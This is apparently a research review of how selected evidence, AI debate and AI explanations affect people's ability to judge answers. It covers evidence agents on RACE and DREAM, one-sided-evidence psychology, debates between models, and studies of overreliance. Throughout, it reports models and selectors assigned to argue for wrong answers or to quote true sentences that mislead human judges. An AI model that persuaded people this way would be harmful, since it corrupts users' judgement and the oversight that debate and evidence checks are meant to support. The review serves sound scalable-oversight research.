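Perez and colleagues conclude that the agents based on BERT find stronger evidence than those based on word matching. On RACE, all of that improvement was for wrong answers. People chose right targets 72 percent of the time on average with both the three word-matching agents and the five BERT agents, but they chose wrong targets 24 percent of the time with the word-matching agents and 30 percent with the BERT agents. On DREAM, the average was higher with the BERT agents for both right targets (79 percent, up from 73) and wrong ones (36 percent, up from 27). A word-matching agent that finds nothing relevant to a wrong answer may return a sentence that doesn't support that answer. On DREAM, people were slightly less likely to choose a wrong answer after seeing the fastText agent's sentence for it than after seeing no sentence.

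When researchers compare selectors by how convincing their evidence is, a selector can score higher because it supports true answers better, false answers better, or both. Researchers can't tell which from an evidence-only test unless it includes cases where the selector supports a wrong answer.

Persuaders who can argue freely have a similar effect. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a partner secretly instructed to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. People working alone got 70.2 percent right. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answers, they got 82.4 percent, and when it argued for the wrong ones, 55.1 percent. Paid human persuaders moved people less in both directions, to 78.0 and 62.4 percent.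 The chat partners could make things up, whereas an evidence agent can only quote, so it is more surprising that quotes alone can make a wrong answer so convincing.

Current models can react to explanations much as people reacted to the sentences on RACE. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation. On average, a plain explanation lowered the share of wrong answers the models rejected from 42.4 to 29.7 percent, and the share of right answers they rejected from 23.3 to 12.6 percent. Average $d'$ did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because accepting more right answers almost made up for accepting more wrong ones. However, two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with an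 explanation than without one.

### Three rival answers at 99 percent

One DREAM passage is a conversation between a man and a woman about the next fifty years. The man predicts that machines will become hard to tell from humans, that a computer will work like the human brain, and that people may one day move their spirit into a new body. When the woman objects, he says this is only his "personal imagination". The question is what they are talking about, and the options are "Computers in the future", "People's imagination" and the correct answer, "Possible changes in the future".

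For each of the three options, the search agent found one sentence that gave the larger BERT more than 99 percent confidence in that option. At most one of these answers can be right, so the model's confidence on this question is almost no indication of whether an answer is correct. It depends on which sentence the agent picked. All three sentences are real quotations from the passage, and each is somewhat relevant to the option it supports or at least shares words with it.

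This version of BERT answered only 64.9 percent of DREAM questions correctly when given full passages, but better models can also be highly confident in one side of mixed evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave current models fact-checking claims with both supporting and opposing evidence, and told them to answer "conflicting" in such cases. On 150 claims that annotators had labelled conflicting, four models still chose one side 21 to 48 percent of the time. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a panel of three models read both kinds of evidence and rejected the claim with an average confidence of 0.96. Unlike BERT, which saw one sentence at a time, these models were given the evidence for both sides together.

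Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, tried a similar idea on reviews. Their system extracts one set of words to support a positive rating and another to support a negative one. People guessed the rating from one extract, with the rest of the review blocked out. Across six aspects of beers and hotels, people shown extracts for the true rating guessed it 81 to 96 percent of the time. Those shown extracts for the opposite rating guessed wrong 53 to 69 percent of the time, where chance is 50. The instructions had warned people about tricks such as blocking the "not" in "This is not bad".

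An extract chosen to support the wrong rating can still be accurate evidence about something else. In one example, the reviewer likes how a beer looks ("two inches of frothy light brown head") but not how it feels in the mouth ("really light body like water"). The second phrase is misleading only because the rating was for appearance. For hotel cleanliness, people identified the intended aspect of a misleading extract only 13 percent of the time. Selecting whole sentences, as Perez and colleagues did, prevents the trick with "not", but a selector can still quote a true sentence that answers a different question.

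### Sentences from competing agents

Perez and colleagues also let the agents compete. In the version shown to people, the agent for each option picked one sentence, and the reader saw the picked sentences in their original order. When agents pick more than once, each agent's choice also depends on what its rivals have already picked. On RACE, people saw 3.3 sentences on average instead of 18.2. The average is below four because agents for different options sometimes picked the same sentence.

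In one RACE example, the question is what causes many big fires. The passage gives people's carelessness as the cause, but it also mentions the other answer options: cigarettes, dry grass and fires that start on their own. People who saw only one agent's sentence chose that agent's answer, while those who saw all four sentences answered correctly.

| What people read | RACE accuracy (%) | DREAM accuracy (%) |
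|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 82.3 | 93.0 |
| Sentences chosen by people | 73.5 | 82.3 |
| Best competing agents | 73.2 | 83.8 |
| Average of all eight kinds of competing agents | 69.8 | 77.8 |
| Sentences most similar to the question (fastText) | 69.7 | 79.1 |
| First sentences of the passage | 61.8 | 68.5 |
| Question and options only | 52.5 | 43.3 |

Perez and colleagues point out that people kept about 90 percent of their accuracy while reading a fifth of the text, which is useful for saving reading time. The result is less impressive given that people scored 52.5 percent on RACE without any text. The full passage added 29.8 points, and sentences chosen by the best agents recovered 20.7 of them, or about 70 percent. Sentences chosen for their similarity to the question, without regard to any answer, recovered 58 percent of the gain.

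Even the gap between 73.2 and 69.7 may be due to chance, since it is only 3.5 points on 100 questions and 73.2 is the best of eight results. The average over all eight kinds of agent is practically the same as the score for question similarity on RACE, and slightly lower on DREAM. Different agents also did best on each dataset. Two word-matching agents led on RACE, while the best agent on DREAM, a search with the smaller BERT, scored 69.9 on RACE. The experiment shows that people can answer well from a few relevant sentences, but it gives little reason to think that picking sentences to argue for rival answers works better than picking them for relevance.

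Strong evidence for wrong answers may also mislead people who see it alongside evidence for the right answer. On DREAM, people answered 75.0 percent of questions correctly with sentences chosen by the larger BERT's agents, compared with 83.8 percent for the smaller one's. Perez and colleagues attribute this to a pattern in the one-sentence results, where the larger model found more convincing support for wrong answers and less convincing support for right ones.

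### Longer passages and harder questions

Models gained more clearly from competing evidence when they had to handle unfamiliar material. Perez and colleagues trained a BERT judge only on short RACE passages, about ten sentences long, and tested it on passages of about thirty. Here the agents competed in pairs. If $E_i$ is the evidence that agent $i$ picks in a pairing, the final score of option $a_i$ among $n$ options is its average probability over all pairings:

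$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p(a_i \mid E_i \cup E_j,\, q,\, A).$$

With the full long passages, the judge model answered 44.1 percent of the questions correctly, only slightly more than a model that saw just the options (40.2 percent). With the sentences the agents selected, it reached about 50 percent. Random sentences gave 44.7 percent, so shortening the text was not enough to produce the gain. On long DREAM passages, sentences from a BERT search raised the same judge model's accuracy from 65.0 to 68.9 percent. A judge model trained on middle-school questions improved from 50.7 to 53.0 percent on high-school questions.

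Perez and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents capture something general about answering questions. When given a single sentence selected by a learned agent, other judge models did choose that agent's option more than 46 percent of the time on RACE, compared with 25 percent by chance. But on the long RACE passages, the best result (50.2 percent) came from fastText, which learns nothing from the judge model's outputs, so much of the benefit there probably comes from finding text related to the options. On short passages like those it was trained on, the judge model did about as well with the full text as with the selected sentences.

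### Choices without confidence ratings

Perez and colleagues recorded which option people chose but not how sure they were. Of the 31.1 percent of answers that matched a wrong target on RACE, about half would probably have matched it without any sentence. The others may have come from people who took a weak hint because they had nothing better, or from people the sentence fully persuaded. In the first case, confidence ratings would have been low, and the evidence would have scored poorly on an evidence-only test. In the second case, the misleading sentence would have passed the same test.

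The models in Cai and colleagues' experiment rated their certainty by choosing between "definitely" and "probably" correct or incorrect. When a model had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation changed this to "definitely correct" 23 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a vacuous explanation, which gave no support for the answer. People may not change their minds as completely, since the questions were about images and the explanations were written to justify the answer.

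A small change to the 2019 test would show whether people's confidence reflects the quality of the evidence. For each question, the selector would pick one set of sentences to support the right answer and another to support a tempting wrong one. Different people would see each set, answer the question and rate their confidence. If 74 percent are "quite confident" with the first set and 40 percent with the second, confidence partly reflects the quality of the evidence. If the figures are 74 and 70 percent, and the second group mostly gives the wrong answer, high confidence shows only that the selector is good at finding support for whatever answer it starts from.

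## One-sided evidence and the effect of showing the other side

People who know they are seeing only the support for one answer could ask what the selector left out and lower their confidence. Psychology experiments suggest that people mostly fail to do so, even when the omission is obvious, although the effect on their confidence is fairly small.

### Predicting a jury's vote from one side's arguments

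Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students summaries of six legal cases. In one case, a drugstore had a union official arrested for trespassing after he insisted on talking to staff on the shop floor. Most students read only one side's arguments in some cases and no arguments in others, while a separate group read both sides of every case. All the students predicted how many people, out of twenty who had read both sides, had voted for the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained the true number.

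The task made it easy to allow for the missing side. The instructions repeatedly reminded students that the jurors had read both sides' arguments, and the arguments added no facts to the summary. Students who had read only the plaintiff's side still predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 among those who had read only the defendant's side and 11.3 among those who had read both.

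Students who had only one side also gave narrower ranges, averaging 10.4 votes wide compared with 11.1 for students who had both. They should have given wider ranges, because they knew less about what the jurors had read. Their predictions were no more accurate. The average error was 4.4 votes with only the plaintiff's side, 3.6 with only the defendant's, and 3.6 with both.

A difference of 0.7 votes is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and it is small compared with how overconfident everyone probably was. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, an average error of 3.6 votes would require a 90 percent range about 15 votes wide. Reading both sides brought students only slightly closer to that width.

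The difference seems to be real, because it appeared again in a second experiment, in which 203 students watched videos of actors playing the lawyers. The ranges were 7.9 votes wide when students saw one side and 8.6 when they saw both. The effect on the predictions themselves was much larger, with a gap of almost five votes between students who saw opposite sides.

The gap between predictions from opposite sides was widest when both sides had strong and about equally persuasive arguments, and narrow when the jurors mostly agreed. This pattern comes from only six cases, but it makes sense because leaving out a weak argument changes little.

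In a further experiment, 149 students each read one side of two cases. Before making their predictions, half of them rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than those they had read. This single question reduced the gap between the predictions of students who had read opposite sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The average rating was close to "equal", so students did not think the other side had a weak case. Apparently they had not considered the other side's case until they were asked about it.

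Sixty percent of the students who answered this question also expected to be more confident if they saw both sides, the opposite of what happened in the other experiments. The result shows that thinking about the missing side makes predictions less biased, but Brenner and colleagues report no ranges here, so it doesn't show whether people also become less sure of their predictions.

### Half of the arguments about a school

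Brenner and colleagues told their students that something was missing, but someone who reads a few selected sentences may have no idea what the rest of the text contains. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested this situation in *The illusion of information adequacy* with 1,261 people recruited through Prolific. The title refers to people's tendency to assume that they have enough information, because they rarely consider what they might lack.

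Participants read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, then recommended either merging it with another school or keeping it separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

People who read only half of the arguments rated their information as just as adequate as the control group did, and felt just as competent to decide. Their recommendations depended heavily on which half they had read. About 88 percent of those who read the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with about 23 percent of those who read the arguments against it and 55 percent of the control group.

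Participants who read half of the arguments rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who read all of them. When some participants then read the missing half, their confidence fell from 71 to 67, and their final recommendations matched the control group's overall. Reading one side first therefore had little lasting effect on the decision, at least for a made-up problem that nobody had strong opinions about.

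The participants had no way of knowing that half of the arguments were missing, as Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge, so they were not clearly wrong to feel well informed. The question also had no right answer against which to check their confidence. The experiment therefore shows that one-sided information makes people surer, but not that they were too sure. People in an evidence-only test are somewhere between these participants and Brenner and colleagues' students. They can usually tell that they are reading an extract, but not that it favours one answer.

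Effects of this size could still distort such a test. The difference in confidence was 0.30 standard deviations here and about 0.25 in the jury experiment. If confidence is normally distributed and 74 percent of people are "quite confident" with one-sided evidence, a drop of 0.25 standard deviations would reduce this to about 65 percent. That drop of about nine points is as large as the difference between the extracted chains and the supporting facts in the 2019 test, so a selector could raise the share of confident people by a few points by leaving out whatever conflicts with its answer.

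### Reasons against one's own answer

People may also build a one-sided case in their own heads. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In their first experiment, 73 people answered ten questions normally. For another ten questions, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option and rated how strong it was. Listing the reasons made them less overconfident, except when they were 90 percent sure or more.

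The ratings suggest why people are normally too sure. Confidence rose with the strength of the main reason for the chosen answer (correlation 0.66), but was unrelated to the strength of the main reason for the rejected answer (0.00) or against the chosen one (−0.02).

A second experiment with 200 people tested which kinds of reasons improve calibration. After choosing an answer, people wrote down one reason supporting it, one contradicting it, or one of each. Only the group that wrote just a contradicting reason became significantly better calibrated. Writing a supporting reason changed nothing, probably because people already think of one without being asked. People found contradicting reasons hard to produce, and Koriat and colleagues excluded eleven who mostly wrote supporting reasons instead. The result held with these people included.

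More surprisingly, writing one supporting and one contradicting reason did not clearly help. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the contradicting reasons in this group often just qualified the supporting ones. Asking people to "consider both sides" may therefore help less than asking them for the best objection.

These correlations do not prove that people ignore evidence against their answer. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) reviews experiments in which confidence and accuracy do not change together, and finds little support for the idea that confidence depends only on evidence for the chosen option. For example, when people judge which of two circles has more dots, they are less confident when the numbers are 100 and 99 than when they are 100 and 80. If they considered only the circle they chose, they should be more confident with 100 and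 99, because they choose the circle that seems to have more dots, and the larger of their two estimates is higher on average when the second circle has 99 dots than when it has 80.

Rahnev's review concerns perception, where both options are on the screen. Koriat and colleagues' participants had to think of the contrary evidence themselves, and in an evidence-only test the selector may have removed it. People may well neglect rival evidence only when they can't see it. Rahnev also finds that confidence and accuracy rarely diverge, and that the divergence is often moderate when they do, which fits the small differences in the jury and school experiments.

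### Questions with and without another side

Many HotpotQA questions, unlike legal disputes, don't have two sides. The ten paragraphs for the Corliss Archer question mention other government positions, such as Lord High Treasurer, but nothing in them suggests that Shirley Temple held that post. A person who reads all ten has no reason to doubt "Chief of Protocol" and may even become surer of it after seeing that no other actress fits. For such questions, the jury experiment gives no reason to expect that selected evidence inflates confidence.

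If the selector has instead picked a sentence about the wrong actress, the missing sentence about Temple is strong enough evidence against the answer to settle the question. Showing it should make people abandon the wrong answer and become confident in the right one, whereas hearing the second side of a legal dispute usually leaves them less certain.

An ambiguous question can have more than one right answer. If the selected evidence mentioned only Temple's post as Chief of Protocol, people would probably be more confident in that answer than if they also saw her two posts as ambassador. The ambassador posts would make it less clear which answer the researchers want, but they wouldn't make the first answer any less true.

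The jury experiment applies most directly to questions on which sources disagree, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. A selector could find real quotations for either answer, and a person who saw only one set would have much the same problem as the students who read one lawyer's arguments.

An evidence-only test that mixes factual and contested questions could miss the problem of one-sided evidence. Showing more of the text might raise confidence on factual questions and lower it on contested ones, leaving the average unchanged. Researchers would need to separate the two kinds of question first. They would also need to look at right and wrong answers separately, because lower confidence is an improvement only if it occurs mainly on wrong answers.

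### Excerpts and arguments for two answers

The obvious remedy for one-sided evidence is to show the other side. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this remedy in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, using questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen professional writers read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters and with up to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a reader chose their answer, five times as large if that answer was wrong.

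The readers, 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All could search the story. Some also saw the excerpts for both answers, and others saw the excerpts and the arguments. On the largest group of questions, about half the total, readers were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with the excerpts and 71.7 percent with the excerpts and arguments. They were also most accurate on the other questions when they saw the excerpts without the arguments.

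Quotations for both answers helped by about five points, and arguments built on those quotations added nothing. Part of the benefit may have come from navigation, since clicking an excerpt took readers to its place in the story. Readers also tended to choose the answer with more excerpts. Each additional excerpt raised an answer's share by 2.8 percentage points, or 4.2 when arguments were included. A fair comparison therefore needs about the same amount of evidence for each side.

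In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had come to distrust and ignore the arguments. Ignoring them is sensible when half are misleading, but it also removes any benefit from the good ones. Parrish and colleagues suspect that the arguments failed partly because each writer worked alone, so neither side responded to the other. They did not report readers' confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing both sides made readers less sure of wrong answers.

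### AI debates about Covid claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, let the two sides respond to each other. People judged whether claims about Covid-19, including the one about cloth masks, were true. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, then read three rounds of argument and answered again. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued for "true" and "false". In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time. The models could cite web pages, and people could question the models but couldn't read the sources themselves.

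The study included 68 people, half of them sceptical of vaccines and masks, and analysed 448 sessions of each kind. The single-adviser sessions fall into two groups, depending on whether the adviser argued for the truth. The figures for these groups combine results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for people who initially agreed with the adviser and people who initially disagreed.

| What people read | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
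|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser arguing for the truth | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser arguing for the falsehood | 230 | 61% | 37% |

A single adviser had a strong effect in both directions, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The Brier score, which measures how well people's confidence matched whether they were right (lower is better), improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a single adviser. Always saying "50 percent" would score 0.25, which is better than people did after hearing only one side.

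The comparison depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. If an adviser is right in a share $r$ of cases and people respond as they did here, their accuracy will be about

$$0.84\,r + 0.37\,(1-r).$$

With one-sided evidence, people would get more than the 70 percent right that they reached after debates if the system's accuracy, $r$, is above roughly 0.7. If the system were right 90 percent of the time, people would get 79 percent right. They would get 90 percent right by simply accepting all its answers, so debate is most useful when nobody knows which answers to trust.

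The debate figures may also somewhat overstate how much debate helps. Rahman and colleagues ran the single-adviser sessions first, then picked 51 of the same 68 people for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then they also had more practice. They started out about as accurate as the full group, so they didn't know much more about Covid, but careful readers may gain more from any argument.

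The study also covered claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges, so the evidence that debates help people comes only from the Covid claims. On both subjects, a single adviser arguing for the wrong side sharply lowered the models' accuracy, while debates had steadier effects.

### AI debates about unfamiliar technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of selected participants by using different people in each condition and giving each person only one debate. The topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which it did, or only funded research that it later judged unpromising. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025,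 wrote the arguments for both sides and also acted as the single adviser, again defending the false statement in half of the prepared cases.

| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Accuracy before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Confidence before and after (0–100) | 58.2 → 67.9 | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Right answers that people gave up | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Wrong answers that people corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |

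The single adviser raised people's confidence by 16 points from its level before they read anything, while their accuracy fell slightly. The debate raised confidence less, by about 10 points, and accuracy also rose. Some increase in confidence is reasonable in both formats when people start out knowing almost nothing.

The 16-point increase in accuracy after debates probably overstates their benefit. The debate group began below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. In groups of this size, chance could also explain the difference between the final accuracies of 57.6 and 48.8 percent. The changes people made to their answers are better evidence of a benefit. After a debate, people corrected 35 percent of their wrong answers and gave up 11 percent of their right ones. After hearing a single adviser, they changed right and wrong answers about equally often.

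In two other experiments, Carro and colleagues had 232 more people read debates and then discuss them in groups. Reading alone, before any discussion, raised accuracy from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in one experiment and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent in the other. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent, so about 10 points is a more realistic estimate of the gain from reading a debate.

Language models gained less consistently in the same study. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 79.0 (possibly by chance) and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Carro and colleagues think the stronger models already knew most of the facts, so they learned little from the debates but still read a well-argued case for the wrong statement. All of these models are much weaker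 than the best models of late 2026.

### Why debates helped in some experiments

The experiments differ partly in what they compared. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help readers who can already see the story and excerpts for both answers. The two later studies compared a debate with baselines that are much easier to beat, either people's own first guesses or an adviser that was wrong about half the time. Parrish and colleagues also found that readers did better with excerpts for two answers than with the story alone, so the results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

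The amount of new information matters as well. Carro and colleagues note that earlier debates tended to help judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see, and did not reliably help otherwise. In both AI debate studies, the arguments were people's only source of information besides what they already knew. In Parrish and colleagues' study, by contrast, the arguments were mostly interpretations of excerpts that readers could already see.

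The later debates also let each side reply and gave people more time. A session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, compared with 90 seconds in Parrish and colleagues'. Time alone may not explain much, since Parrish and colleagues found in pilot tests that limits between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference. None of the three studies varied replies while keeping everything else the same, so it is unclear how much the replies contributed.

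For selected evidence, it may be enough to quote the strongest sentences for a rival answer, without adding arguments. This resembles the competing evidence agents that Perez and colleagues tested. It requires a rival answer worth considering, but a debate produces a case for the other side even when there isn't a good one. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who gave up a right answer after a debate had read an invented case for a false statement. A system forced to argue both sides of the Corliss Archer question would also have to invent a case, and might make people doubt an answer that the evidence already settles.

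## Whether selected evidence helps people catch wrong answers

People in an evidence-only test have to find an answer, whereas users of a working system usually already have the system's answer and must decide whether to accept it. Evidence that lets people answer a question should help with that decision too, because they can work out their own answer and compare it with the system's, though they may not bother.

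### Answering a question and checking an answer

Answering a question from selected evidence can give a different result from judging a system's answer with the same evidence, as an example from *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) shows. Asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered "30" and gave a Wikipedia sentence saying that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, 15 in each. Someone who saw only the question and this sentence would probably answer "15", but many people who also saw the system's answer accepted "30".

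In some systems, the search for evidence starts from the answer. GopherCite, a DeepMind model that Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe, first writes an answer and then picks a quotation for it. With $q$ for the question and $d$ for the documents, the probability of a given answer and quotation is

$$P(\text{answer}, \text{evidence} \mid q, d) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, d)\; P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, q, d).$$

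When the answer is wrong, the last factor favours a quotation that fits the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues' system works in the opposite order, but its reader model has to take the answer from the selected sentences. A wrong answer will therefore often seem to have some support there too.

Checking also needs different measures. Let $r$ be the share of the system's answers that are right, $H$ the share of right answers that people accept, and $F$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. The share of correct decisions is then

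$$rH + (1-r)(1-F).$$

Overreliance means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. $F$ measures this directly, and $1-F$ is the rate at which people detect errors. An evidence-only test has no $F$ because it gives people no answer to reject.

### A full article, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how people check answers that a language model has extracted from a text. Their 162 participants, recruited through Prolific, judged answers to five questions about each of three articles on threatened animals, such as where the study took place and what its main finding was. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, wrote both the right answers and plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30 percent of the total. One wrong answer gave Alberta, Canada, as the location for an article about a Scottish grouse.

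Three groups of 54 people each had a different kind of help. The first group could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer and the name of the field, such as "Location of the study". The third saw the same model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. Everyone rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 5. Irons and colleagues replaced people who mostly ignored the help, so the results apply to people who looked at it.

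| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows can be calculated from overall accuracy and acceptance if exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong. With accuracy $A$ and acceptance $C$, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is $F = (0.3 - A + C)/0.6$.

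The three groups were about equally confident, but people shown explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people shown the full article, and about three times as many as people shown passages. The difference hardly shows in overall accuracy, because most of the answers were right and someone who accepted all of them would have been correct 70 percent of the time. The differences in accuracy were not significant ($p = 0.08$).

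With passages, people spent almost 13 seconds less per answer than with the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they also rejected more right answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. This doesn't prove that passages are as good as the article, because the study was only large enough to reliably detect medium-sized or larger effects.

Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers. The group averages give a $d'$, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, of about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations. In the RACE experiment, sentences that an agent had picked to support an answer had much the same effect. If each group kept accepting answers at its observed rates, the explanation group would have the highest overall accuracy whenever the system was right more than about 82 percent of the time,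 but it would still accept the most wrong answers.

The instructions to participants may have made the explanations more persuasive than they deserved to be. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But they had told the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. Someone who believes that an independent checker has approved an answer has a fairly good reason to accept it. The experiment shows that people can't easily recognize when a one-sided justification is misleading, but a model that actually checked for errors might help them more.

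The wrong answers also had little support in the articles. People shown passages could reject Alberta, for example, because no paragraph about grouse in Scotland makes it look like the right location. They would probably find it harder to catch an error that came from misreading a real sentence, as in the baseball example.

Irons and colleagues also compared short answers, such as a location, with lists and summaries. For short answers, the kind of help made no clear difference to accuracy. For longer ones, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. People with passages accepted fewer of the longer answers than people with the article, perhaps because they rejected what they could not fully confirm. The main finding of the grouse study, for example,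 was that feeding predators cut nest predation from 53 to 22 percent and raised chicks per hen by 130 percent. Someone given a passage with only one of these figures could not check the rest. This problem would rarely appear with HotpotQA's short answers.

### Explanations and links to sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of links to sources. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Theta was right half the time, which participants didn't know. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

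| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was right | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

When Theta was wrong, people were about as confident with an explanation alone as with sources alone (5.47 and 5.43). But they agreed with 83 percent of the wrong answers when given an explanation and 68 percent when given sources. Confidence alone would not have shown this difference. Part of the confidence with sources was justified, since more people had rejected Theta's answer and were sure of a right one.

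These levels of overreliance are probably higher than in ordinary use, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the levels themselves. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. With no support, participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Even with sources alone, the best condition overall, they answered only about 53 percent of the questions correctly.

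Like explanations, other aids can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that connect a model's reasoning to facts in the question or text. With highlights, people checked answers nearly 25 percent faster and recognised 84 percent of right answers instead of 79, but they caught fewer wrong answers (55 percent). In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, which compared model explanations with retrieved passages, the 80 crowdworkers also relied too much on wrong explanations.

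An explanation can help people catch a wrong answer when it contains a visible mistake. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People still agreed with 69.7 percent of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred on only three questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap.

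A system can also look for contradictions and point them out. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had 90 people rate the accuracy of ten statements about online shopping data, four of which were wrong. One group saw the steps of each calculation, with errors in red. Others saw program code with its output, or neither. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), people rated the wrong statements −2.17 on average with the marked steps, 0.03 with code and 1.63 with neither.

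The first of these figures mostly shows that people trust red marks. The marks were always correct, but a real system will sometimes miss errors or mark a right answer as wrong. The result for code is better evidence of people's own checking, because nothing in the code pointed out the mistakes. Law and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured how accurate the statements seemed, not whether people made better decisions.

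### Whether people read the evidence

When a system provides the answer, people can skip the evidence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked on a source for about a quarter of the answers that had sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't use them. Some of this difference may exist because people chose whether to click, and more careful participants may have been more likely to do so.

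People read much more of the evidence when it is on the same page. In an experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use a system's verdicts on eight claims, one of them that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the verdicts, half of which were wrong. Each claim came with two evidence documents that opened with a click. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

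The easier access is a likely reason, but Warren and colleagues' participants were also checking public claims, which may have seemed more serious than trivia questions. The explanations also referred directly to the documents, but that can't account for all the reading, because people without an explanation read the most. In that group, 83 percent opened everything, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups with explanations.

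| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the system's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| All participants | 73.4% | 35.7% |

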